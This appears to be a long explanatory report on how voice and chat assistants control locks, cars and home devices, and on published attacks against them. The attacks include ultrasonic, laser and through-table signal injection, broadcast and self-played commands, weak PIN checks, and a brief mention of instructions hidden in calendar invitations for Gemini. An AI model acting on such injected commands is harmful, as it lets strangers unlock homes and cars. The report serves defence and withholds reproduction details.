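# Security of controlling cars, homes and other devices by voice and chat

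## How a spoken or typed request moves a physical device

A conversational interface is a voice or chat assistant that lets a person operate a device in ordinary language. Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant brought these interfaces into homes in the 2010s, at first for music and timers and soon for lamps, thermostats and door locks, and carmakers fitted them to dashboards. Amazon and Google have since rebuilt their assistants around large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text. In these newer assistants, the LLM interprets requests and chooses which device functions to call. An assistant that can take actions through software as well as answer questions is an agent. Engineers call the physical change a request produces, such as a lock turning or a lamp going out, actuation.

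Controlling devices by voice and chat creates a security risk because a sentence can now unlock a door or a car, as a key does. Almost anything can produce that sentence, including a stranger at an open window, a television or a line of text in an email. Researchers have published many attacks on these systems. This report gives only the principle, conditions, result and remedy of each attack, and omits anything that would help a reader repeat it.

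### From the kitchen to the bolt

Suppose a woman in her kitchen says "Alexa, unlock the front door" to an Amazon Echo speaker, and the door has a smart lock from Schlage, a brand of the lock company Allegion.

The speaker's microphone picks up sound all day. Software on the speaker checks that sound for the wake word, the phrase that makes a device start treating speech as a command ("Alexa", in this case). Speech recognition then turns the audio that follows into text, mostly on Amazon's servers. Newer Echo speakers handle some common commands themselves, but the design still depends on the cloud, according to Tuya, which sells connection technology to makers of smart devices.

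Amazon's software then identifies the operation (unlock) and the target (whichever device the household named "front door") and packs both into a message called a directive. The directive also carries information that authenticates the customer, as Amazon explains to device makers. Amazon leaves unlocking switched off until the owner enables it in the Alexa app. To enable it, according to Schlage (2023), the owner logs in to the app, enters her password and chooses a four-digit PIN, which Alexa from then on asks for aloud before it will unlock the door.

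The directive goes to an add-on, a small program written by the lock maker that runs on Amazon's cloud computing service. The add-on checks the authentication information and passes the order to the lock maker's own servers. It relies on account linking, which gives an assistant lasting permission to operate the devices in a user's account with another company. The owner linked her accounts once, probably on the day she installed the lock, through a standard procedure called OAuth 2.0. At the end of the procedure, the lock maker issued an access token, a string of characters that stands in for her password. According to Allegion's *Getting Started with the Schlage Home API*, this token lets outside software reach the servers that control the lock. The token shows that someone once linked the two accounts, but it doesn't identify who is making the request.

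Finally, the lock maker's servers send the order to the lock, a motor pulls back the bolt, and the lock sends its status back up the chain as locked, unlocked or jammed. According to Amazon, the servers of another lock maker, August, monitor each lock for changes, so Alexa can also report when someone has turned the bolt by hand.

In Tuya's account, the device at the end of the chain does not need any indication that a command came from Alexa. A lock can act on the same message whether the owner or an intruder spoke, so any check on the speaker has to happen earlier in the chain.

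Checks on a request to unlock a door can happen in different places. Matter, a shared technical standard for home devices, lets Alexa control a lock locally, without going through the maker's servers, so any check those servers used to make has to happen elsewhere. Users hear much the same request for a PIN from Alexa and Google Assistant, but the company that checks the PIN seems to differ. Under Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a set of rules for makers whose products work with Google Assistant, the unlock order first goes to the maker's servers, which send it back with a demand for a code. Assistant asks the user for the code and returns the order with the answer attached, and the maker's servers then judge whether the code is right. Amazon's unlock directive has no field for a code, and the owner sets the code in the Alexa app, so Amazon seems to do the check.

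### The same request in a car, and in a text chat

In a car, the last step from the assistant to the device can be local. Some cars run Android Automotive, Google's operating system for the vehicle itself (Android Auto, by contrast, runs on the driver's phone). On those cars Gemini, Google's LLM assistant, controls functions such as the climate system through the operating system, Android Authority reported, so the command doesn't pass through a second company's servers. The language model itself may not be local, since Volvo Cars offers Gemini only to drivers whose car has an active internet connection. Since 2022 Volvo owners have also been able to control some functions by speaking to a device at home or to a phone, according to Volvo Cars' *Google Gemini is coming to your Volvo with Google built-in*. These commands can come from outside the car, so they cannot depend on who is sitting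 in it.

A car's physical state can determine whether a command is safe, which is rarely true of a house. "Unlock the doors" is routine in a car park but dangerous on a motorway.

A text chat skips the microphone, wake word and speech recognition. The assistant identifies the user by the account that is signed in, so it treats whoever holds the phone as the owner. When a user connects the Gemini app to Google Home, the company's smart-home app, Gemini gains control of every home and device in that account, including any that the user adds or that others share with her later. If she allows it, some actions work while the phone is locked. But Gemini won't carry out "unlock the front door" itself. It opens the Google Home app or offers a link to it, and the user finishes the job there with an on-screen control. The same help page warns that home controls are "for convenience only, not safety-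 or security-critical purposes", although the product line includes garage doors.

### Fixed commands and language models

Older assistants match speech to a list of phrases. In Amazon's system for device makers, each type of function comes with a set of ready-made phrases, and Alexa maps a phrase from the set to a directive. Users had to learn the right words. According to Tom's Guide's *Gemini for Google Home is out of beta*, only very specific phrases worked before generative AI. The list was useful for security because somebody could, in principle, read all the phrases that opened a door.

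In an LLM assistant, by contrast, the model receives the user's words together with descriptions of the functions available to it, and it writes one or more tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something. LLMs do not come with the ability to operate other software, so Amazon built what it calls an all-new architecture to let the models behind Alexa+, its LLM assistant, call outside functions and string the calls together. The user no longer has to name the device or the action. In Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, the remark "It's dark in this room" is enough to adjust the lights. Google gives the example of a driver who says "It's foggy and freezing in here", and Gemini responds by turning up the heat and switching on the window defroster.

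With a language model, there is no longer a fixed list of sentences that open a door, so nobody can review them all. The model may also read the user's email, calendar or a web page, and text in any of these can act as a command. Researchers showed this by hiding instructions for Gemini in calendar invitations. The same request can also produce different results. Amazon says in its account of Alexa+ that LLMs "often give different answers to the same questions", which it calls unworkable for controlling devices in a home. The company says it built new systems to ground the answers, but gives little detail on how they apply to a lock.

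The device end of the chain has changed much less. Google's *Smart Home LockUnlock Trait Schema* specifies the command a lock maker receives, which has one required value, true to lock or false to unlock. Everything after the tool call is still conventional software with a small number of possible inputs, so a programmer can write firm rules there.

### What these assistants operate in late 2026

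Google launched Gemini for Home, the LLM assistant for its speakers and displays, in October 2025. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists 20 countries with early access. A household that switches cannot switch back, and the new assistant becomes available to everyone in the home. Google will retire the old Assistant on home devices on August 2, 2027, according to *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026). Gemini for Home controls lights, thermostats, ovens, robot vacuums, garage doors and door locks. It can also follow a command that the speaker corrects midway, such as "turn off the coffee maker, actually, I mean on", an example from *100 new ways to make your day easier with Gemini for Home* (Alexander, 2026). Since May 2026, users have been able to describe an event, such as a particular car entering the driveway, and have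 other devices react when a camera detects it, without anyone speaking (Google, 2026).

Alexa+ also controls household devices. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) lists device brands including Yale Home (locks), Moen Flo (water monitoring), Bosch and Whirlpool. In its main example, Alexa+ picks one of a washing machine's 30 cycles after a parent mentions a dirty football shirt and a cold-wash label. Amazon reports that customers who upgrade to Alexa+ use their smart homes nearly 50% more in the first month. A Consumer Reports reviewer found it a much better assistant and a big step forward for smart-home control, with occasional weird glitches like those of other chatbots.

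Carmakers are also widely adopting LLM assistants. *DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026) lists Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Tesla and Renault as having added or announced them, and General Motors and Volkswagen have reported similar work. General Motors says that more than four million of its cars in the United States are due to get Gemini, according to T3's *Millions of Android Automotive cars are finally getting Gemini*. Google's published examples of car controls cover only climate and seating, and Google tells drivers not to rely on Gemini for safety-related matters. Other carmakers' assistants control more of the car, including the headlights in at least one case.

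The companies have put much of their visible effort into speed. Google's 2026 release notes describe cutting up to 1.5 seconds from commands to lights and plugs, and *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that a further round of speed improvements was complete by late November. Every security check adds back some of that delay, which is a reason to be selective about where to put the checks.

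### Seven questions before anything moves

A system that opens a door on request has to settle seven separate matters, even if its designers didn't consider them separately. The table shows how each one applies to the front-door example.

| Question | Where the answer comes from | Who answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Was a person present? | The microphone and the wake-word software | Assistant company |
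| Who was it? | Recognition of the voice, or a spoken PIN | Assistant company; for the PIN, the lock maker under Google's rules |
| Whose account is it? | The token from account linking | Lock maker issues the token, assistant company holds it |
| Whose instruction was it? | The step from text to tool call | Assistant company |
| Did the assistant understand it correctly? | Speech recognition and interpretation | Assistant company |
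| Is the action permitted now? | App settings, the maker's servers, the lock itself | Both companies |
| Does the user truly mean it? | A question back to the user | Assistant company asks; the lock maker can demand it under Google's rules |

The lock maker receives only an order and a token, so it has almost no way to know whether the user is present, who gave the instruction, or whether the assistant understood it. It therefore has little basis for rejecting an order that is wrong but well formed. A carmaker knows more, especially about what the car may do at its current speed.

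Authentication means establishing who is making a request. Authorization means deciding whether that person may have this action done in the present circumstances. Confirmation is a further sign from the user that she wants a specific action, which the system asks for before doing it. The three are easy to confuse because an assistant carries out all of them by asking a question. A PIN is modest evidence of who is speaking, whereas a spoken "yes" shows only that somebody said yes. Google therefore advises makers against yes-or-no questions for security devices.

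An assistant that interprets a request correctly must still decide whether to act on it. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of test cases for this decision in car assistants. If a driver in a parked car asks for 72 degrees, the assistant should set the temperature. If a passenger in a parked car asks to unlock all the doors, it should ask for confirmation first. If a driver at highway speed asks to turn off lane assist, it should leave the driver to do so by hand, even though the request is clear and comes from the right person.

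### Grading actions by harm and by undoing

How much checking an action deserves depends on how much harm it can do and how easily someone can undo it. Turning off a reading lamp needs little checking, because a mistake does little harm and the user can ask for it back on.

A command to turn off a boiler takes a second to reverse, but a house that has gone cold takes hours to warm, and in a hard frost its pipes may burst before anyone notices. An unlocked door takes seconds to lock again, but a burglar may already have come in. Turning off a car's headlights at speed is the most dangerous of these examples. The driver can ask for them back at once, but at 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second, so a three-second exchange with an assistant means more than 80 metres of dark road. A Lynk & Co car crashed after its assistant misunderstood a request and turned off the headlights. The risk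 of a command therefore depends on whether someone can reverse it before it causes harm, which depends on the state of the car or house as much as on the command. Turning off the headlights in a garage is about as serious as turning off a lamp.

Google's rules for device makers already grade commands in this way. They require a PIN to unlock a lock, disarm an alarm, open a door, garage, gate or window, switch off a camera, or reboot a router, but not to switch on a light. The requirement depends on both the device and the direction of the change, so switching off a camera needs a PIN while switching off a lamp does not, and locking a door needs a weaker check than unlocking it. Makers can also vary the check with circumstances, for example by asking for a code only when the owner's key fob is not near the door.

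Most items on the compulsory list would be useful to a burglar. The only item related to heat is air conditioners in Japan, where the user must confirm a change of temperature setting. Elsewhere, Google lets the maker decide whether a heater or boiler requires any confirmation.

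## Commands that no one in the room gave

Only the microphone and the wake-word software, at the start of the chain, can establish whether a person spoke a command. The software looks for a pattern of sound. A person usually produces this pattern, but a recording, ultrasound or a beam of light can too.

Signal injection means making a microphone register a command that nobody present spoke. The survey *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) covers attacks in which the signal lies outside the range the sensor was designed to measure, so the people in the room notice nothing.

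Signal injection differs from voice cloning, in which an attacker plays an imitation of the owner's voice to pass as her, and the defence is to check who is speaking. Signal injection often needs no imitation, because many smart speakers accept commands from any voice. It also differs from the everyday case in which someone in the room says something that resembles a command while talking to somebody else, perhaps a colleague called Alexa, and the assistant misinterprets it.

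A command from a television is harder to classify, because everyone in the room can hear it and the microphone works as its maker intended. It counts as signal injection here because nobody in the room gave it, but the defences against it differ from those against ultrasound.

### Why microphones register ultrasound and light

People can hear sounds up to about 20 kilohertz, or 20,000 vibrations a second, and sounds above that are called ultrasound. Phones and speakers don't need ultrasound, so their makers put a filter after the microphone to remove it before the signal reaches the speech software.

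The trouble starts ahead of the filter. A microphone has a thin membrane that moves with the air, and a small circuit that turns the movement into a voltage. If these parts were perfectly linear, the voltage would be a scaled copy of the sound, and the filter would take out all the ultrasound. Real parts are slightly non-linear. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, model the output for an incoming sound *s* as

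output = A·s + B·s²

where A is the ordinary amplification and B sets the size of the distortion. Suppose *s* is the sum of two tones with frequencies f₁ and f₂, both too high to hear. Squaring the sum multiplies the tones together, and by a standard rule of trigonometry

2 cos(2πf₁t) cos(2πf₂t) = cos(2π(f₁ + f₂)t) + cos(2π(f₁ − f₂)t)

The filter removes the tone at f₁ + f₂, which is even higher than the original tones. The tone at f₁ − f₂ can fall within the range of speech, in which case the filter lets it through and the microphone produces an audible tone that was never in the air. A more complex ultrasonic signal can produce a whole spoken sentence in the same way.

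Because the distortion is weak, the ultrasound has to be loud. But loudspeakers are non-linear too, and one driven hard enough begins to play the command audibly, so bystanders hear it (Roy, Shen and colleagues, *Inaudible Voice Commands*, 2018). This kept the early attacks to short distances.

Light can also carry a command to a microphone. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, aimed a laser at the opening of a microphone and varied the laser's brightness to match a recorded command. The microphone output the recording as if it had picked it up as sound. To find out why, they opened a microphone and lit its parts separately. The strongest signal came from the chip that processes the membrane's movement, because light striking a semiconductor creates a current. Covering the chip with opaque resin stopped that signal, but light on the membrane still produced one. They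 attributed this to an effect Alexander Graham Bell discovered in 1880, in which light makes a material vibrate.

Radio interference is a third way to inject commands. Kasmi and a co-author used it to induce voice commands in smartphones through their headphone cables, according to Zhang and colleagues.

### Ultrasound across a desk, a room and a table

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 device models, including phones, a tablet, a watch, laptops, an Amazon Echo and an Audi Q3. The devices ran seven speech systems, among them Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant at the time. Each device except the car sat in a laboratory facing an ultrasonic speaker, and a trial counted as a success only if the device recognised every word. Nearly all the devices recognised the commands. The commands placed phone calls, opened a website and switched on airplane mode, which cuts off a phone's connections.

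The distances were short, from 2 cm to 175 cm depending on the device, with 165 cm for the Echo. Phones running the same assistant could differ greatly, so the researchers concluded that success depended mainly on the microphone and its circuits. Noise also mattered, as an Apple Watch recognised the airplane-mode command every time against recorded office noise but only 30% of the time against street noise.

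The results for homes and cars were weaker than the summary suggests. The researchers gave the Echo a command to open a back door, but they measured whether it recognized the words and don't report that a door opened. In the Audi, they reached the navigation system from 10 cm away after somebody had switched on voice control by hand, so an attacker would already have to be in the car.

Song and Mittal, working at Princeton at the same time, attacked from somewhat farther away. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), their commands worked on every attempt against an Android phone at 3 metres and on 80% of attempts against an Echo at 2 metres. But Roy and colleagues, whose own paper has the same main title, report that this attack became partly audible at its longest range.

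Roy and colleagues tried to remove that limit by dividing the command among dozens of small speakers, which kept the array's audible leak below the threshold of human hearing. They played 984 commands to an Echo and 200 to phones, with household and office noises in the background. The Echo responded to half of the wake words at about 7 metres, and a Samsung phone did so at about 9 metres. Amplifier power limited the range, so better equipment would probably have reached further.

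The paper begins with a scenario in which an attacker standing on the road opens somebody's garage. The experiments partly support this scenario. The attack worked from outside a house when the windows were open, but failed when the doors and windows were closed, because glass and walls weaken ultrasound. A household with a speaker near an open window in warm weather is therefore still at risk.

Solid objects carry ultrasound much better than air does, but the attacker must be able to touch them. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) attached a small device to the underside of a table and sent commands through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. The attack worked on 15 of 17 phone models and through three of four kinds of table (metal, glass and fibreboard). On a metal table it worked over 9 metres, the length of the longest table they could get. Clutter on the table and the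 direction the phone was facing made no difference.

Yan and colleagues also added a hidden microphone so they could converse with the assistant. They turned down the phone's volume so that people nearby were unlikely to notice the replies, had the assistant read out a security code sent by text message, and made calls in an imitation of the owner's voice. Access to these codes matters for homes and cars because many services use them to confirm logins. The attacker must first get under the table, however, so the method suits an office or café better than a stranger's home.

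### Light through a closed window

Light Commands showed that an attacker could control devices with a laser, without coming near the house. Sugawara and colleagues tested 17 devices, including smart speakers, a camera, a thermostat, phones and a tablet. They counted a device as vulnerable at a given distance only if it recognised four different commands three times in a row. With a laser no stronger than a legal laser pointer, they controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the full length of the corridor they tested in. Phones needed a stronger laser and responded at 5 to 10 metres.

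A laser attack is easier in a corridor with the microphone facing the beam, so the researchers also ran a more realistic trial. They stood a Google Home upright on a fourth-floor windowsill and aimed the laser from a bell tower 75 metres away. The command went through a closed double-glazed window at an angle, while wind shook the beam. Closed windows had blocked Roy's ultrasound but made almost no difference to the laser.

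The researchers then looked at what a person could do after reaching the speaker:

- **A door lock.** The August lock asked for a PIN, but it accepted codes as short as one digit and allowed any number of wrong guesses. A program that spoke one code after another took about 36 hours to go through every four-digit code.
- **A garage door.** The voice-controlled opener they examined asked for no code at all.
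- **A Tesla Model S.** Through an add-on from another company, they could find the car, unlock its doors and boot, and run its climate control, all without a PIN. They could not start it unless the key was near.
- **A Ford.** Ford demanded a PIN to unlock the doors or start the engine remotely, again with no limit on guesses. The engine stopped as soon as anyone shifted the car out of "Park", so an intruder could get in but could not drive away.

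In both cars, the last barrier was in the vehicle itself, and it held even though every earlier check had failed. The attack went through a speaker in a house rather than the car's own microphone, so linking a car to a home assistant can expose it to anyone able to send the speaker commands through a window.

The PIN results also show that it matters which company checks the code. Alexa stopped accepting codes after three wrong attempts, and the user then had to use the phone app. Google Assistant left the check to device makers, and some did it badly. Limiting wrong guesses and setting a minimum code length would fix this without a new microphone.

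The attack needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, so putting the speaker where nobody can see it from outside stops an attacker beyond the window, at no cost. It also needs careful aim, although a wide beam from a modified torch made aiming easier at 10 metres. Thick fabric over the microphone may block the beam. The speaker's indicator lights come on as usual, so anyone looking at it will notice.

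### Television, and the household's own loudspeakers

The best-known cases of devices acting on commands that no one in the room gave needed only an ordinary television broadcast. In January 2017 a San Diego station reported on a six-year-old girl who had ordered a dollhouse through her family's Echo. The presenter repeated the girl's request on air, and viewers complained that their own Echo speakers had tried to order dollhouses. That April, Burger King broadcast an advertisement in which an actor asked Google's assistant about the chain's hamburger, and viewers' Google Home speakers read out an encyclopedia entry. In September, characters in the cartoon *South Park* gave commands to home assistants, and viewers found alarms set for the next morning and crude items on their shopping lists.

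None of these did much harm, mainly because nobody had chosen a harmful command. But one sentence set off speakers across a whole country, and the sender knew nothing about any of the homes. Within hours, Google stopped its speakers from responding to the Burger King recording. Burger King got round the block by airing new recordings, since blocking one recording doesn't block others of the same sentence.

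Amazon later described a broader method. It stores acoustic fingerprints of advertisements it knows about in advance, and also looks for many devices sending the same sound to its servers at the same moment, which rarely happens when people speak. This should work well against broadcasts, but it does not protect a household that an attacker has singled out, since only one device would send the sound.

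Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) found in *Alexa versus Alexa* that an Echo Dot smart speaker carried out commands in audio that it was itself playing. An attacker could supply the audio by tricking the user into opening a malicious add-on that played an internet radio station, or by pairing a phone with the speaker over Bluetooth during a visit to the house. The attacker could use the add-on method from anywhere, but it was possible only in the United States. In three volunteer households, the researchers paired a phone in about 25 seconds without anyone noticing, and they could later reconnect from outside through one or two walls.

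"Alexa versus Alexa" reports detailed tests of a third-generation Echo Dot, which obeyed commands played through its own speaker, and confirms the same flaw in the fourth generation. Using a second flaw that kept the device from lowering its volume after the wake word, the researchers switched off the lights in 14 of 15 attempts, placed phone calls in 11 of 15, changed a linked calendar in 8 of 9 and bought products in 5 of 5. Their main figure of 99% correct commands applies when the device stands near objects that reflect the sound back to its microphones. Most of the 18 owners they surveyed kept it in such a place. The researchers list door locks among the devices an attacker could operate, but lights were the only household devices they tried to control.

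Alexa sometimes asked the user to confirm the action. The recording then played a "yes", and Alexa went ahead. Spoken confirmation therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the sound in the room.

The obvious weakness of the attack is that people can hear it. Everyone in the same room or in an adjacent room with the door open heard the commands, but nobody further away in the house did. An attacker would have to choose a time when the family was asleep or out. Hiding the commands in music might have solved this, but when Esposito and colleagues tried it, at most 2 in 100 clips got a complete command through.

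In a related but more worrying trick, the researchers opened an add-on that stayed active in silence, answered in Alexa's voice and passed on realistic replies, so users believed they were talking to Alexa. It intercepted all 41 commands that the volunteers spoke. All of them noticed that the speaker was slow but put it down to a fault, and only one restarted the device. Such an add-on could also obtain the front door PIN by asking for it.

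*Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) describes an attack that places voice commands at the very top of the range of human hearing. Most adults cannot hear these frequencies, but ordinary loudspeakers can play them, so the victim's own equipment can deliver the command as part of a sound clip from the internet. In one version a phone plays the clip and its own assistant responds, and in the other the clip plays on one device and a second device nearby carries out the command.

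*Uncovering the unheard* (2023), a statement by the University of Texas at San Antonio, names Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana as affected. Gizmodo listed unlocking doors and disabling alarms among the possible commands. The attacker's distance, which limited all earlier ultrasound attacks, hardly matters here. The attacker can be on another continent, because only the distance between the household's own speaker and microphone matters. Headphones prevent the attack, because the clip no longer plays in the room.

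### Defences, and who tested them

Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that suppress ultrasound before the non-linear parts can convert it. Their evidence is one phone, the iPhone 6 Plus, which woke to an ultrasonic wake word at 2 cm but recognised none of the commands that followed. Apple may not have intended this resistance, since the later iPhone 7 Plus recognised commands from 18 cm. Roy and colleagues think that adding a microphone for ultrasound would be enough to detect the attack, though this would require new hardware. Sugawara and colleagues propose blocking light-based attacks with a barrier that sound can go around but light cannot. They did not build one, and their experiment with resin showed that covering only the chip would not be enough.

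Software can instead look for traces of the distortion in the recording, which would protect devices that people already own. The squared term in the formula leaves a trace below 50 hertz, where human speech has almost no energy, and the trace rises and falls with the voice. Roy and colleagues built a detector that looks for this trace and tested it on 5 hours of people speaking and 7 hours of ultrasonic attacks, both published ones and their own. It caught 98 to 99% of the attacks, and 97 to 98% of its alarms were correct; the ranges reflect differences between summaries in the paper. When they tried to defeat the detector by adding noise to hide the trace, the noise raised the energy below 50 hertz, which again revealed the attack. Zhang and colleagues' own detector classified all 14 test recordings correctly, but that is too few to show much.

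These results come from the people who designed the detectors, and more than half of the audio they tested was an attack, whereas almost none is in an ordinary home. If a detector wrongly rejected one genuine command in a hundred, a family that gives 20 commands a day would have one refused about every five days, and might never face a real attack. A manufacturer could avoid most of these false refusals by running the check only on commands such as unlocking a door.

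This kind of detector also covers only one route into the microphone. It would miss commands from a television, which produces ordinary sound without ultrasonic distortion. It would probably also miss commands sent by light, because Sugawara and colleagues saw no noticeable distortion when they injected a test tone with a laser.

Most smart speakers have several microphones, so they might detect an injected command by comparing the levels that each one records. Ultrasound fades quickly in air, so microphones about 7 cm apart should record it at different levels, while a voice from across the room reaches them almost equally. Roy and colleagues found that this difference separated attacks from speech very well, until they aimed two beams from opposite sides and the difference shrank. They gave up the idea for that reason, and because many phones and appliances have too few microphones. A single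 laser should produce an even clearer difference, since only one microphone receives the command. The devices that Sugawara and colleagues tested had several microphones and acted on the laser anyway, so evidently none of them made the comparison. A wide beam that covers all the microphones might defeat it, but Sugawara and colleagues did not test whether it would.

A liveness check tests whether speech comes from a living person who is present rather than from a loudspeaker or another source. Esposito and colleagues describe two published approaches. One detects low frequencies that loudspeakers produce and human voices do not. The other measures the flow of air from a speaking mouth, which needs a sensor that the Echo Dot lacks. In principle, either would block commands from a television, ultrasound or the smart speaker itself. Esposito and colleagues tested neither, but they argue that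 a good check would need training on recordings made with the smart speaker's own microphones and loudspeaker, in several positions in a room.

The simplest liveness check is a question whose answer changes each time. Sugawara and colleagues suggest it against laser attacks, because an attacker 75 metres away behind closed glass cannot hear the question. It would do much less against Yan's table attack, in which a hidden microphone picked up the replies. The check depends on whether the attacker can hear the assistant, which makers cannot know in advance.

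A speaker that plays commands to itself is easier to protect, because it already has the audio it is about to play and can search it for the wake word and ignore any match. A patent on detecting self-generated wake words dates from 2013, yet the Echo Dot still responded to itself nine years later. Esposito and colleagues reported their findings to Amazon, which rated them medium severity.

Users can block every attack described here by switching off the microphone, but 89% of the owners in Esposito's survey rarely or never did so, since it makes a voice assistant useless. SciTechDaily reported that Yan's team recommended putting a phone on a tablecloth, because soft woven fabric blocks much of the vibration from the table.

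The makers' clearest changes concern permissions. In the Light Commands tests, a garage door opened without a code, but Google now requires a PIN for garages too. The PIN protects against every kind of injection, including kinds not yet invented, as long as the attacker doesn't know it. Sugawara and colleagues point out that someone can overhear a spoken PIN, and that owners say it aloud more often when more commands require it.

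### Old devices, new assistants and missing victims

All of these experiments took place before Google launched Gemini for Home and before most households had heard of Alexa+, so they don't show how the new assistants respond. But the results depended heavily on hardware, and a household that switches its existing speaker to Gemini keeps the same microphone. A new assistant on an old speaker should therefore be about as exposed as before, unless its maker has added a check in software.

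LLM assistants may make injection slightly easier. Zhang and colleagues found that long commands failed more often than short ones because one wrong word could spoil them, while commands that needed only a keyword or two worked better in noise. An assistant that dims the lights after a vague remark can probably also act on a garbled command. This is an untested guess, but newer speakers may also have better microphones. Repeating the 2017 to 2023 tests on devices now on sale would show whether injection has become easier.

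Broadcasts have set off smart speakers in real homes many times. Every published case involving ultrasound or lasers appears to be an experiment or a demonstration, and nobody seems to have documented a burglary or car theft using either method.

The absence of reports is stronger evidence against some kinds of attack than others. It is good evidence that no one has used injection widely, because a mass campaign would leave strange commands in the histories of thousands of accounts, as happened after *South Park*, and people would complain within hours.

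The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no careful burglar has used such a command. The victim hears nothing, the door shows no damage, and the account's history shows what looks like an ordinary unlock request. Sugawara and colleagues used these histories to confirm that their laser had worked. In Esposito's field study, half of the participants realised that a device had connected to their speaker, but none of them suspected an attack. A family that comes home to an unlocked door will probably blame whoever left last. Assistant companies could search stored recordings for the distortion that Roy and colleagues describe, but none seems to have published such a search.

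Another explanation for the lack of recorded cases, and probably the main one, is that breaking a window is easier. To get in with a laser, a burglar needs a clear view of the microphone and a lock linked to the device, and if the lock has a PIN, many hours to guess it.

### A shout through the letterbox

A visitor outside the house could push open the letterbox and shout at the speaker in the hall to unlock the front door. No filter would stop him, because his live voice reaches the microphones through the air like anyone else's. It has no distortion to detect, and the microphones all pick up consistent signals. He would also pass every liveness check, even one that asks a random question, because he could hear the question through the slot.

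This case shows that "present", in the definition of signal injection, has to mean close enough for the microphone to pick up a natural voice. The visitor is present in that sense, so his shout is not signal injection. The system has correctly found that a person gave the command, but it still has to check who he is and whether he may open the door. If he instead plays a recording from a phone through the slot, that is signal injection, because nobody present has spoken the command, even though the sound and the result may be the same.

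According to Sugawara and colleagues, makers of smart speakers treated anyone near enough to be heard as a legitimate user, and relied on walls, locked doors and closed windows to keep everyone else out of earshot. The visitor exploits this assumption. When the researchers tried an unfamiliar voice on Google Home and Alexa speakers, the speakers refused to make purchases but accepted security-critical commands such as unlocking a door. Even a perfect liveness check would not have stopped the visitor from giving those commands in his own voice.

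## Recognising who is speaking

A visitor who gives a command through the letterbox can get in because the smart speaker in the hall obeys any voice. An obvious remedy is to make it obey only the people who live there. Speaker recognition, unlike speech recognition, means judging who is talking from the sound of their voice.

Assistants use speaker recognition both to identify users for convenience and to authenticate them, and these jobs need very different levels of accuracy. Identification works out which member of the household is speaking, for example to read out the right person's calendar. A mistake may reveal one person's appointments to another. Authentication checks that the voice is really the owner's, for example before unlocking the front door, since the speaker may be a stranger or someone imitating the owner. Software that is right 95 times in 100 is accurate enough to choose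 a calendar but not to control a lock.

### What the makers say a voice profile is for

Amazon's guide for companies that write Alexa add-ons, *Add Personalization to Your Alexa Skill*, warns that "Personalization isn't authentication" and that developers can't rely on it "when it's essential to know the identity of a person". Its page for customers, *What Is Alexa Voice ID?*, lists calendars, music and reminders as uses. The only listed use that restricts access lets an owner limit shopping to recognised members of the household.

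Google says Voice Match, its speaker recognition feature, helps its products tell people apart, respond hands-free and hear better in noise. In an older help page, Google warns that someone whose voice resembles the owner's "might be able to access your personal results", including calendar and email. Google also lets households using Gemini for Home restrict searches of their camera history to people with a matching voice.

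Google once let people unlock their phones by voice. PhoneArena's *Nexus users will soon be able to use a Trusted Voice* reported that the company warned at launch that a recording or a similar voice could fool the feature. Google dropped it from the Pixel 3, and 9to5Google reported that all Android phones would lose it from 2019. 9to5Google's *Google might be planning to remove & replace Android voice unlock* explained that a matching voice could still bring up email and calendar entries on a locked phone, but anything more needed a password or fingerprint.

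Apple's position is less clear. *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini* lists controlling "secure accessories" as one reason to set up a voice profile on Apple's smart speaker, but adds that the speaker may send some requests to the owner's iPhone for authentication. Apple World Today described an older rule that let users lock a door by voice but always required the phone to unlock it. In December 2025 the phone was still involved for at least one owner, who complained on Apple's forum, in *How can I bypass HomeKit security restriction for hands-free garage entry* (2025), that this defeated the purpose of the speaker.

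One unverified report suggests that requiring users to continue on their phone before Siri unlocks a door matters for security. In *HomePods can unlock lock doors*, a thread on the MacRumors forum, StumpyBloke reported that a HomePod in a home running test versions of Apple's software unlocked the front door for a visiting friend. StumpyBloke said Siri mistook the friend for the owner, though the two "sound nothing alike". Another forum member tried the same command and was told to continue on the phone, as usual. The unlocking was probably caused by a bug.

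### How a voice becomes a profile

Apple's *Personalized Hey Siri* (2018) describes in unusual detail how the company made its phones respond, for the most part, only to their owners. The phones had been waking up when other people said "Hey Siri".

The owner first says five short phrases. A neural network turns each one into a list of 100 numbers that summarises the voice. Apple trained the network to tell 16,000 users apart, with about 150 recordings of each. Ideally it produces nearly the same list for one person in a kitchen and in a car, and clearly different lists for two people in the same kitchen. The phone keeps the five lists as the owner's profile.

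When somebody says the wake word, the phone makes a new list *x* and compares it with each stored list *v*:

score = average of (x · v) / (|x| |v|)

Each term is the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. If the score is above a fixed threshold, the phone wakes. It also adds the new list to the profile if the profile holds fewer than 40 lists.

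Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also refuses the owner more often. Only a better summary of the voice reduces both errors. Apple's best version ignored its owner 5.2% of the time and woke for somebody else 3.2% of the time, compared with 9.8% and 11.9% for an earlier version. That is good enough to stop phones responding to each other's owners, but it would be a weak lock. Another person's voice got through about one time in 31, whereas a random guess at a four-digit PIN succeeds one time in 10,000.

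Household commands are also short, so the software has little speech to analyse. *Investigation of Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Models for Enhancing Short-Utterance Speaker Verification* (2025) still describes short utterances as a weakness of speaker recognition. The researchers tried generating extra speech in the user's voice from a short sample. Comparing only the generated speech hardly helped, but combining its summary with that of the original sample measurably improved recognition.

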